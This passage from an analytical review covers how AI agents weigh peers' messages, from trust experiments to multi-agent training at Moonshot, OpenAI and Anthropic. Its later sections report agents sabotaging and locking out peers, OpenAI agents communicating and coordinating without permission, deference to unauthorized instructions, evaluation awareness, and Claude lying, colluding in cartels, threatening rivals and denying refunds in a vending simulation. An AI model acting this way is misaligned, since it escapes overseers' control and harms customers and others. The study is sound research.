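| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that the 4-billion-parameter model with ECL beat the 30-billion-parameter model without the record, by 90.0 to 81.1 per cent. On GPQA, it won by 70.0 to 65.0 per cent, a difference of two questions out of 40. These results show that knowing who has been reliable can help more than using a larger model. When both models had the record, the larger one did better, so the results don't show that the small model is a better judge.

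Much of the benefit came from the two-step procedure rather than from training. The untrained Qwen 3-4B scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro when prompted to follow the two steps. Training helped more on GPQA, raising accuracy from 57.5 to 70.0 per cent. In a milder test, where peers differed in ability but all tried to answer correctly, training sometimes lowered accuracy. When Qwen 3-4B saw only the peers' answers, training reduced its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 82.2 to 71.1 per cent.

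### When a trusted peer turns wrong

The last column of the table shows how trusting a record can hurt performance. Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop as proof that ECL works, because the swap would not affect a model that ignored the record. That is true, but the drop also means that the models accepted a trusted peer's answers that they might otherwise have rejected. GPT-5-mini had a much smaller drop than the others, probably because it relied more on its own assessment of the current answers.

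Whether the record is worth using depends on how often reliable peers fail. Using it raises Gemini 3 Flash's score by 11.1 points when the trusted peer is right and lowers it by 22.2 points when that peer and another have swapped roles. The record therefore helps on average if swaps affect fewer than a third of questions, which is an easy condition to meet when peers are honest and their ability changes slowly.

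The record can do more damage when every peer is wrong. On GPQA, with only the peers' answers visible, DeepSeek V3.2 then scored 57.5 per cent without the record and 45.0 per cent with ECL. When the researchers had the model solve the question before seeing the peers' answers and use its own solution in the final step, its accuracy rose to 65.0 per cent. Its score in the ordinary test also rose, from 82.5 to 87.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash recovered only part of its loss, scoring 72.5 per cent without the record, 35.0 per cent with ECL and 55.0 per cent with its own solution added. Zhou and colleagues think that training should also include such misleading peers.

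### Unanimous peers

Models without a record have even less to go on, and often follow the group. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions. Each model answered alone and then saw the answers of six scripted peers, which gave no reasons. The table gives the share of initial answers that the models changed:

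| Peers' answers | Right answers changed to wrong | Wrong answers changed to right |
|---|---|---|
| Three right, three wrong in different ways | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong, with the same answer | 62.9% | |
| All right | | 51.5% |

Compared with the divided group, unanimous wrong peers hurt the model by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers helped it by only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is easier than correcting it. They acknowledge that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that a bare answer may not show it why it was wrong.

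The choice of baseline also widens the gap. In the divided group, the right answer had three votes and each wrong answer only one, so these peers were already helping the models. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent of its right answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong answers when they were unanimously right. It seems to have followed any unanimous group, yet it still appears easier to mislead than to correct when measured against the divided group. Gemma-2-9B mostly resisted both kinds of unanimous group, giving up 18.4 per cent of its right answers and correcting 5.0 per cent of its wrong ones.

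Unanimity can also spread a mistake. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models switched 56.8 per cent of their initially wrong answers to that answer, compared with 20.7 per cent when the peers were divided. They switched to a unanimous wrong answer about as often as to a unanimous right one. A group that starts with several different mistakes can therefore end with one shared mistake, which a vote count would show as agreement.

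Job titles had a similar effect. The researchers gave some peers titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to these peers' answer when it was right and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. A sender can have a title without ever having been right, but needs at least some right answers to build a record of them.

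Generic prompts mostly made the models less likely to change their answers, rather than teaching them to tell right peers from wrong ones. When all their peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 63.9 per cent of their right answers. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 36.5 per cent, but also made them less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reflect before finalizing an answer reduced it to 41.2 per cent, but also reduced the share of corrections they accepted when their peers were unanimously right, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent.

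### The limits of self-knowledge

A system might instead let an agent revise its answer after hearing from its peers, and then block the harmful revisions. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) points out that a revision does harm only if the first answer was right. To decide whether to block a revision, the system therefore has to know whether the first answer was right, and if it could tell that reliably, it would hardly need the peers.

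Hu measured how well signals from a model, such as its stated confidence and its internal activity, separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Across six families of models, the best signals ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 64 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95 per cent of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the helpful ones too. Judging revisions from the model's written reasons worked no better than chance.

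This limit matters more in groups of live models, because each revision becomes evidence for the other agents. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71 to 100 per cent of the time, while groups that began mostly wrong reached it at most 32 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 made no difference. The groups were small and were mostly copies of one model. More varied groups might do better, although the few mixed groups that Hu tried scored below their best member.

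Training may still improve judgement. Persuasion-balanced training made models keep more right answers without accepting fewer corrections, so a model may have information about its own reliability that it doesn't use. Hu recommends adding outside information, from an external check or retrieved evidence, before the agent revises its answer, because filtering afterwards adds no new information.

A track record also gives an agent outside information about the sender, which the agent's confidence in its own answer does not. In ECL, however, the agent itself judges whether a peer's past answers were right, so a peer that shares its misconceptions can look reliable. A record based on test results or other confirmed outcomes would avoid this problem.

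### What a script cannot teach

The ECL experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to judge messages without co-training. A small model learned from prepared text to find a reliable source and use its answer, with no partner that learned or even reacted. But neither ECL nor KAIROS included a comparison with co-trained peers, so we don't know whether co-training would have taught better judgement.

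Scripted peers also make the task easier than it would be outside the experiment, because their reliability is fixed apart from the swaps in the final tests. A dishonest agent could give good answers until others trust it and then mislead them when the stakes are highest. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash faces 99 questions worth one point each and a final one worth 100. If the trusted peer is right on the first 99, the model scores about 11 points more on them with the record than without it. If that peer then swaps roles with another on the last question, the model scores about 22 points less on that question with the record. The record therefore lowers the model's total score, even though the swap affects only one question in a hundred, far below the one-third limit.

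A trainer can script peers to betray the learner, but scripted peers don't change when it finds a defence, and they can't discover which arguments work on that particular learner. The imposters in the Among Us study trained against the crewmates, so they could adapt to what the crewmates believed.

The peers also can't answer questions. In the maze, an agent that doubted a report of an empty branch could have asked the sender which rooms it had visited. In both KAIROS and ECL, the learner can only read the messages and choose an answer, so it gets no practice in asking for evidence or judging the reply. Its answer also never reaches the peers, so it can't learn that a peer's opinion may repeat the learner's own earlier mistake.

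Fixed partners could fill some of these gaps. They can answer questions, and a trainer could prompt one to earn the learner's trust and then abuse it. But an opponent that learns would be better at finding weaknesses the trainer had not thought of.

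## Tests of whom today's models believe

Most of the experiments that trained agents to judge messages used small open models, but companies run much larger models in groups. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes how several generations of Claude models behave with other agents. One experiment tests whether a model stops believing a source that lies, and another tests whether a group believes a member who contradicts what the others seem to know.

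Anthropic tested how well finished models judge messages. Because these models differ in size, age and training all at once, the results can't show whether a model learned to do this from co-training, scripted peers or something else.

### Four scouts, one of them a liar

In the scout test, a listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information comes from four scripted peers, called scouts. Each scout reports on part of the world, for example the speed of one route, and the parts overlap. One scout tells lies that matter to the decision, at a rate the researchers set. Nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable, so it has to notice that some reports contradict each other.

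Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" identifies the liar once its reports have contradicted those of two other scouts, and ignores it from then on.

Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on route A and 50 km/h on route B. Two honest scouts report 60 for route A, and the liar reports 15. A listener that trusts everyone averages the reports to 45 and takes route B, while a listener that ignores the liar takes route A. If only one honest scout had reported on route A, the listener couldn't tell from the two reports alone which was false. It could still choose correctly if it had caught the liar earlier, so it helps to remember who contradicted whom.

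The more often a scout lies, the more damage it does and the easier it is to catch. Suppose half its lies concern something that two other scouts also report. If it lies 20 per cent of the time, it has a 10 per cent chance of exposing itself at each decision, or 65 per cent over ten decisions. If it lies 80 per cent of the time, the chance over ten decisions is more than 99 per cent. A listener that keeps track of contradictions should therefore suffer much less than a trusting one as the rate of lying rises.

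Mythos 5 came close to this. Its accuracy in choosing routes held near 85 per cent as the bad scout lied more, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Tossing a coin between two routes would get 50 per cent. Anthropic also measured how far each model got from blind trust towards perfect detection of the liar:

share of the gap = (model's score − score from trusting everyone) ÷ (perfect score − score from trusting everyone)

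If trusting everyone scored 60 per cent and perfect detection scored 90 per cent, a model that scored 81 per cent would have closed 70 per cent of the gap. Newer models closed more of the gap, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario.

This is good evidence that a large model doesn't need a warning to work out who is lying, at least when honest sources overlap. The conditions were favourable, though, because there was only one liar, it lied at a steady rate instead of earning trust first, and the honest scouts didn't make the same mistakes.

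Copies of one model often behave alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment chose the same name for their separate versions of a shared program. If two similar scouts each misread a road sign 20 per cent of the time, they could both be wrong up to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent. When both make the same mistake, a listener that distrusts anyone contradicted by two others would distrust an honest third scout who read the sign correctly.

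### A fact that only one member knows

Since the 1980s, social psychologists have used hidden-profile tasks to study how groups pool what they know. In these tasks, everyone knows the facts that favour the wrong choice, but only individual members know the facts that favour the right one. Suppose four agents have to choose between two flats. All four know that the first is cheaper and closer to the station, but only one knows that its building is about to close for a year of repairs. The group will choose the second flat only if that agent mentions the repairs and the others take them seriously.

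Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed the two options and then voted, and a group succeeded if the better option won a majority. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models succeeded between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

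The models could therefore weigh the facts but often failed to pool them. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the right option would get at least three votes 31 per cent of the time, so the weakest groups did worse than chance. The facts that every agent knew evidently led them towards the wrong option. With 400 episodes, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points, far too small to explain Mythos 5's lead.

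Shared facts are more likely to come up in discussion even if nobody prefers them. If each member of a group of four mentions each fact they know 40 per cent of the time, a fact that all four know comes up 87 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 40 per cent. *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a 2025 study of AI facilitators for human discussions, notes that people are also more likely to share information that supports the option they already find appealing.

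Other models behave like Claude models in this respect. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on controlling communication between agents, describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado assembled for language models. Groups of models showed many of the failures that psychologists had found in people.

A hidden-profile score combines sending and judging. If a group always chooses wrongly without the private fact, then:

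success = chance that the member shares the fact × chance that the group then acts on it

If the group succeeds only when the member shares the fact and the group acts on it, a success rate of 30 per cent could mean that the member shares the fact a third of the time and the group acts on it 90 per cent of the time, or the reverse. With a success rate of 85 per cent, neither chance can be below 85 per cent. On this assumption, Mythos 5 was good at both skills, while the other models may have been bad at one or both. Researchers could isolate judging by having a scripted member announce the fact in every episode.

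### Why one level of trust cannot pass both tests

More suspicion would help a listener in the scout test, where the odd one out is lying. It would hurt a group in the hidden-profile test, where the odd one out is right. Suppose an agent accepts a message that goes against everyone else with probability *a*, whatever the message contains. It responds correctly with probability 1 − *a* when the sender is the lying scout, and with probability *a* when the sender knows about the repairs. If the agent faces both situations equally often, its overall success is:

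½ × (1 − *a*) + ½ × *a* = ½

Changing *a* makes no difference. Training a model only for resistance, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did in one of their comparisons, would raise its score on the scout test and lower its score on the hidden-profile test by the same amount. Anthropic compares this kind of trust to a dial that improves one result as it worsens the other.

To do better, the agent has to use something in the message or its source:

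| | Scout test | Hidden-profile test |
|---|---|---|
| Who disagrees with the rest | The liar | The agent with the deciding fact |
| What the message conflicts with | Other scouts' reports about the same thing | The choice the group is leaning towards |
| Correct response | Ignore it | Act on it |

The report of 15 km/h contradicts two scouts that observed the same route. The news about the repairs contradicts only a conclusion that the other agents drew without it, not anything they know. An agent could therefore pass both tests by checking whether any agent in a position to know disagrees with the message.

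It would fail against a liar that invents a fact nobody else can check, such as repairs that aren't going to happen. The agent would need outside evidence, or some knowledge of the sender's past accuracy and interests, to judge such a claim. Neither test included a liar of this kind.

Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which it could not have done just by being more suspicious or more trusting than other models. It must have told the situations apart to some extent, although the scores don't show what clues it used.

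People have institutions to help with this problem. Anthropic points out that reputation discourages manipulation, and that courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. These arrangements change what people gain by misleading others and make mistakes easier to correct, but they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. Training can teach a model to use a track record, as Epistemic Context Learning did, but the model can only do so if someone keeps the record.

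### Sharing discoveries in a search for software flaws

Agents rely less on each other's claims when they search for separate things. In a test of this kind, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, giving them the same instructions and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid.

Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million, or about a third as many flaws per token.

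However, roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the group found about one flaw per 200,000 tokens and the independent agents one per 310,000, which Anthropic considers comparable. The group and the independent agents found mostly different flaws, with 12 in common, so the group missed 9 of the independent agents' 21.

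The group's agents built tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how much the forum contributed, because the group was also free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. A better baseline would be 45 agents with the same freedom and token budget but no forum. The model's capability also mattered a great deal, since a group using the less capable Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

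This is some evidence that current models can share useful discoveries. It is weak evidence about how well they judge the messages they receive, because the separate agent made the final decisions and one agent's mistake did not undermine another's work.

### Does coordination come with intelligence?

Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor better alignment in individual agents naturally produces coordination. The hidden-profile results partly support this, because a model's ability to make the decision alone barely predicted how well a group of its copies would make it. Single agents with all the facts were close to perfect whichever model they used, but group accuracy ranged from 17 to 85 per cent.

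Another experiment supports it. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, and all the games were bad. Groups of 80 using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by having each agent stay in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files, although Mythos Preview belongs to a more capable class of model. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

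Yet in most of the experiments, newer models did better. They were harder to fool in the scout test, and Mythos 5 led by a wide margin in the hidden-profile test. It also did best when Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work.

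This was also a failure of judgement, since the other agents were only following different instructions. Many groups reached a truce after agents recognized this and explained their goals to each other. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before reaching a truce, so greater ability also made it easier to do harm quickly.

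These results fit Noam Brown's view that models come to understand other agents' motives as they become more capable. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that general progress leaves coordination unchanged. The more modest reading of Anthropic's conclusion fits them better, namely that coordination improves unevenly and a better model can still be a worse teammate in some respects.

Newer models also differ in their training, so their improvement may not come from general intelligence. Some of it could come from practice with other agents, including the adversarial training that Anthropic has disclosed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two versions of the same model, one with other agents and one without, and give both the same tests.

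Anthropic thinks the models already have the relevant knowledge. All of them understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus may not be evidence, but they tended not to act on this without prompting. If so, training has to build a habit more than a skill. Repeating the scout test with a warning would help check this. If a Sonnet model did as well as Mythos 5 once warned, it would have lacked only the habit of looking for liars. A general instruction to be careful may not be enough, though, since the prompts Qu and colleagues tried mostly made models less willing to change their answers, even when their peers were right.

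### Later models

Published evaluations of Mythos 5's two successors contain some evidence about related kinds of trust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was the most robust Claude model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. But in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this as a decline from Mythos 5 as well.

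A model can therefore become harder to fool with planted instructions while becoming easier to fool with a false claim of permission. This is another reason to doubt that one general level of trust explains how models respond to messages. The audit did not cover multi-agent scenarios, which the review lists as an acknowledged gap, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 would accept a false claim of permission as readily from another agent.

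Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the November models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. This is encouraging for their ability to send messages, but it is no evidence that they judge other agents' messages well.

Newer models are also more likely to treat a situation as a test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

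Those figures come from a different set of tests, but the same problem could affect the scout test. Four scouts with contradictory reports look like a puzzle, and a model that suspects a puzzle may search for a liar it would have missed in ordinary work. Some of the newer models' advantage could come from recognizing the test rather than from a general habit of checking what other agents tell them.

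## How AI companies train agents to work together

AI companies publish far more about what their groups of agents achieve than about how they train them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, is an exception. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), its technical report on the model of that name, explains which agents learn, what they are rewarded for and which tools they use to hand over work. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about training groups of agents comes from attempts to explain why agents behaved badly.

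### Kimi K2.5: an agent that learns to manage others

Kimi K2.5 has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator can do a task itself or give parts of it to subagents that work in parallel. The orchestrator uses one tool to create a subagent with a name and a written description of its role, and another to assign it a task. Nobody defines the roles in advance. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, describes swarms of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

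Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and their answers count as part of the orchestrator's environment, like the results of a web search. To save computing power, Moonshot starts with small subagents and moves on to larger ones.

The Kimi Team froze the subagents and trained only the orchestrator, to avoid the instability and credit assignment problem of training all the agents together. Training therefore changes only how the orchestrator assigns work and uses the results. The orchestrator might learn to write clearer assignments, or to have two subagents look up the same important figure, but a subagent that misreads a page won't learn to read it correctly.

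The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × bonus for launching subagents + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + score for the final result

The bonus keeps the orchestrator from stopping delegation too early. Suppose that at first it succeeds 40 per cent of the time with subagents and 50 per cent of the time alone. Without a bonus, it would learn to work alone and never get better at delegating, a failure that the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating from 0.4 to 0.6, so the orchestrator keeps delegating and can improve. If its success rate with subagents later reaches 70 per cent, delegating brings a higher reward than working alone even without the bonus.

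However, a bonus for launching subagents also rewards launching them needlessly. The second part of the reward counters this by giving a bonus for subtasks that subagents finish. An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, so Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, and by the end of training the reward depends only on the final result.

Moonshot also limits how long a task may take. It measures time in critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each group that runs in parallel:

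critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, and they need 20, 30 and 50 steps, the stage takes 51 critical steps. If it splits the same work into 33, 33 and 34 steps, the stage takes 35. The limit thus trains the orchestrator to divide work evenly. But it doesn't penalize total work, because an extra subagent adds nothing to the count if it finishes before the slowest one. In s³, by contrast, a successful team loses reward for every token that any member uses.

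Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts never told the model to use subagents, but the orchestrator's use of parallel subagents rose as training went on, as did its accuracy.

### Faster and more accurate, but than what?

The Kimi Team compared the finished swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks:

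| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items from many sources) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The WideSearch score is an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. The swarm also reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its advantage grew with higher target scores. As the target rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value.

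The swarm is faster because searches that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. Its higher accuracy has more than one possible cause. One is that subagents save space in the orchestrator's context, which can make a large difference by itself. When a single K2.5 agent discarded its history each time its context filled up, its BrowseComp score rose from 60.6 to 74.9 per cent. The swarm beat the ordinary agent by 17.8 points and the one that discarded its history by 3.5, though the swarm also needed far fewer critical steps.

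The swarm could also do more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. A fairer test would give the swarm and best-of-N the same total budget. Another useful test would compare the swarm with the same swarm under an orchestrator without this training. Accuracy rose during training, so the orchestrator got better at its practice tasks, but *Kimi K2.5* does not show how much of the final gain came from that training and how much from having subagents.

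### Can a subagent answer back?

Kimi K2.5's subagents have little chance to send messages. According to the description of the tool for assigning tasks, a subagent returns a single message to the orchestrator when it has finished. The other published tools are for searching, browsing and running code, and none lets a subagent write to another subagent or ask the orchestrator a question partway through. A subagent that doubts an instruction can mention the doubt in its final message, but that is too late for the orchestrator to respond before the subagent does the work or leaves it undone.

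Agents can also pass on results through files. In one demonstration, Kimi K2.5 analysed a 24-hour recording of a computer game, split into 32 videos. It gave each video to a subagent, which saved its notes in a file for the orchestrator to read.

In the demonstration, a subagent began its reasoning with "The user wants me to analyze" the video, although the orchestrator had written the instructions. The subagent apparently treated them as coming from the user. That does no harm if the orchestrator passes on the user's wishes accurately, but it gives the subagent no reason to check whether the orchestrator has done so. Swarm training could not have changed this, because the subagents were frozen.

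The orchestrator has a reason to judge what its subagents report, because it can lose the reward for the final result if it accepts a wrong finding. But the subagents made only unintentional errors, and the Kimi Team did not test the orchestrator with deliberately false reports. The best-documented example of company training therefore covers delegation well but provides little evidence about conversation between equals or scepticism towards messages.

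Zarov and colleagues describe Avalon-M1, a system from the company General Reasoning in which the group has a built-in chief executive, but all members learn and share a collective reward. That reward is the sum of the agents' scores, so an agent that helps two others succeed adds 2 to it even if its own attempt fails. Under the s³ rule, which counts only the best result, the same help would add nothing if another member had already succeeded.

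Training every member lets subordinates get better at carrying out assignments and reporting what they find, whereas Kimi K2.5's subagents can't improve during swarm training. It could also teach subordinates to object to a bad order if objecting raises the group's score, but the signal would be weak because every token in the group shares one advantage. And as in the trust game, a subordinate has little to gain from learning when to disagree if the chief executive is nearly always right.

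### What OpenAI has documented

OpenAI discloses less about its training, although its agents have more ways to communicate. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that OpenAI trains and deploys systems whose agents communicate on a shared task through a collaboration tool. In most training and evaluation, agents are meant to stay isolated from each other, but in some fraction of cases a model can delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate among themselves.

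So OpenAI's models practise messaging during training, which nobody could tell from the product alone. The company does not say how it divides the reward, or whether the agents that receive delegated work are also learning. It may train one agent and keep the subagents frozen, much as Moonshot does, or it may train them all together. Either approach would fit Epoch AI's forecast that companies would train agents to coordinate.

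OpenAI's developer guide describes what the finished agents can do. The root agent, OpenAI's name for the orchestrator, can create subagents, which can create others. Every agent can send messages, assign more work, wait for updates, interrupt another agent and list the active agents. A message can go to any existing agent, so as described, two subagents could write to each other directly. A subagent could also ask the root agent about an instruction before following it.

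None of these actions is for checking what another agent reports. In one of the guide's code examples, the developer adds a check in the prompt. Two subagents each look up a proposal, and the developer instructs the root agent to look up one of the proposals itself and use the result to check the comparison. OpenAI also gives the root agent and its subagents written instructions for using the actions. So even models that have practised working in groups during training still need hand-written guidance.

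### Ten thousand agents and 2.7 million messages

The largest known example of such messaging is the work on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. The group that found the solution, with about 10,000 agents running at once, did so on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

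While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. On the other problems in the same effort, they sent one per 77,000 tokens. If the group of 10,000 agents sent all the Navier–Stokes messages, each agent sent about 270 on average, or three an hour.

Even at 50 tokens each, the 2.7 million messages would fill 135 million tokens, about ten times as much as the average agent wrote, so each agent must have seen only a small part of them. Choosing that part well may have mattered as much as writing good messages. OpenAI has not explained how its agents or its software chose which messages each agent saw.

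OpenAI's staff also carried information between the groups. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and then put them into new prompts. The group that solved the problem received this kind of guidance. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares the staff's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". Between groups, then, people and Codex did some of the sending and judging that the agents did within their own groups.

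The run proves that thousands of agents can exchange messages for days and still produce a correct result. It can't show how much the messages helped, because OpenAI describes no comparison with 10,000 agents that worked alone. Several other things could explain the success:

- The internal model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the run.
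- The agents began their final effort with a solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.
- Staff moved agents from other problems to this one once it looked promising.

How much the training contributes is even less clear. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained this model to coordinate, or tested it against a version without such training. A comparison on the scale of Navier–Stokes would take a great deal of compute, but the Euler problem took fewer than 100 agents and about 50 hours. Repeating that run with the messages turned off would measure what they add with much less compute. Park and colleagues made this kind of comparison with teams of up to five agents and found that messages helped on some tasks but not on others.

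The result is also weak evidence about whether agents can learn to judge the messages they receive. An agent that doubts a mathematical claim can work through the argument itself, and a proof checker can verify the proof at the end. Agents cannot use either check when another agent reports what a customer said or which files it has already searched.

### A habit that spread too far

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately communicated with each other and acted together outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI drew several lessons about training from the incident.

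The company believes that the agents developed the habit of communicating in multi-agent training and then carried it into situations where they had no permission to communicate. This is plausible, because a model rewarded for contacting other agents in some of its training learns to treat them as useful. Unless the training also penalizes contact in settings where it isn't allowed, little would keep the habit from spreading to them.

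Another possible explanation is that agents learn to communicate from being rewarded for solving tasks, since they can solve more of them by sharing discoveries. This could happen even if they had never trained in a team. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorized communication became more common during one training run. Either explanation could account for this, because the run could have strengthened a habit from multi-agent training or created a new one. To tell which is right, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with a model that had never trained with other agents.

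If team training caused the problem, a company can change that training. But if agents learn on their own that working together benefits them, the company has to prevent or penalize it wherever agents could communicate. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, likewise considers team training the less worrying explanation. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and infers that Anthropic probably trains its models as subagents in a similar way. If so, the two companies' experience doesn't show which explanation is right.

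OpenAI's other main lesson was that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with" and did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that training models to work as subagents is an important reason they defer to other agents.

One would expect this from purely cooperative training. A subagent that trains under a legitimate orchestrator earns its reward by doing what the orchestrator asks. It may never encounter an agent with no right to give it orders, so it can learn "do what other agents ask" as easily as "do what my orchestrator asks". The two rules give the same results in training and differ only when an agent other than the orchestrator sends an instruction.

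### Teaching distrust of unauthorized instructions

OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and others in which agents have to keep to their original task and permissions even when other agents try to persuade them otherwise. It is also making wider use of graders that consider how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping safely when the task is impossible. OpenAI says many of its advances in alignment are already going into its next generation of models, but it gave no results for the new environments when it announced them.

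How well this training works will depend on the mix of examples it contains. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for following an authorized instruction or refusing an unauthorized one, and 0 otherwise. If 90 per cent of the instructions in training are unauthorized, an agent that refuses everything averages 0.9 and can gain at most 0.1 by learning to tell the two kinds apart. If half are unauthorized, an agent that always refuses or always obeys averages only 0.5. Persuasion-balanced training used a mix of examples for the same reason.

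The wording of an instruction also should not reveal whether the sender was authorized to give it. If every unauthorized message in training asks for something outrageous, the agent can learn to refuse outrageous requests without considering who sent them. A trainer could avoid this by using the same request twice, once from an agent with the authority to make it and once from an agent without that authority, so that only the sender differs.

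Even an agent that did this perfectly would have learned only part of what judging messages requires, because an agent's authority to give an order is separate from the truth of what it says. An orchestrator has the authority to tell a subagent to skip a folder because it is empty, but the folder may contain the file they need. An agent from another team has no authority over the subagent, but may be right that the file is there. Training agents to check permission would help in the first case only if they also learned to question their superiors' factual claims, and in the second case it could make them ignore useful information.

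A useful report on the new environments would therefore give at least the share of unauthorized instructions that agents refuse and the share of legitimate ones they still follow. It would also need to cover senders and kinds of request that agents hadn't seen in training, because the original problem was a habit that agents carried into new situations.

### Claude and the vending machines

Anthropic has also trained Claude to resist adversarial agents. According to Anderson, this training led Claude to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

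Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the adversarial training and to separate training on business tasks. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

Anthropic removed a suspected cause and the effect vanished, which is better evidence than OpenAI has offered for its explanation. But Anthropic removed two kinds of training, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Business training alone might have taught Claude to put profit first, and the adversarial training might have strengthened that tendency or had no effect. Opus 4.8 may also have differed from earlier models in other ways. Training two more versions of the model, each with only one of the two kinds of training, would show how much each contributes.

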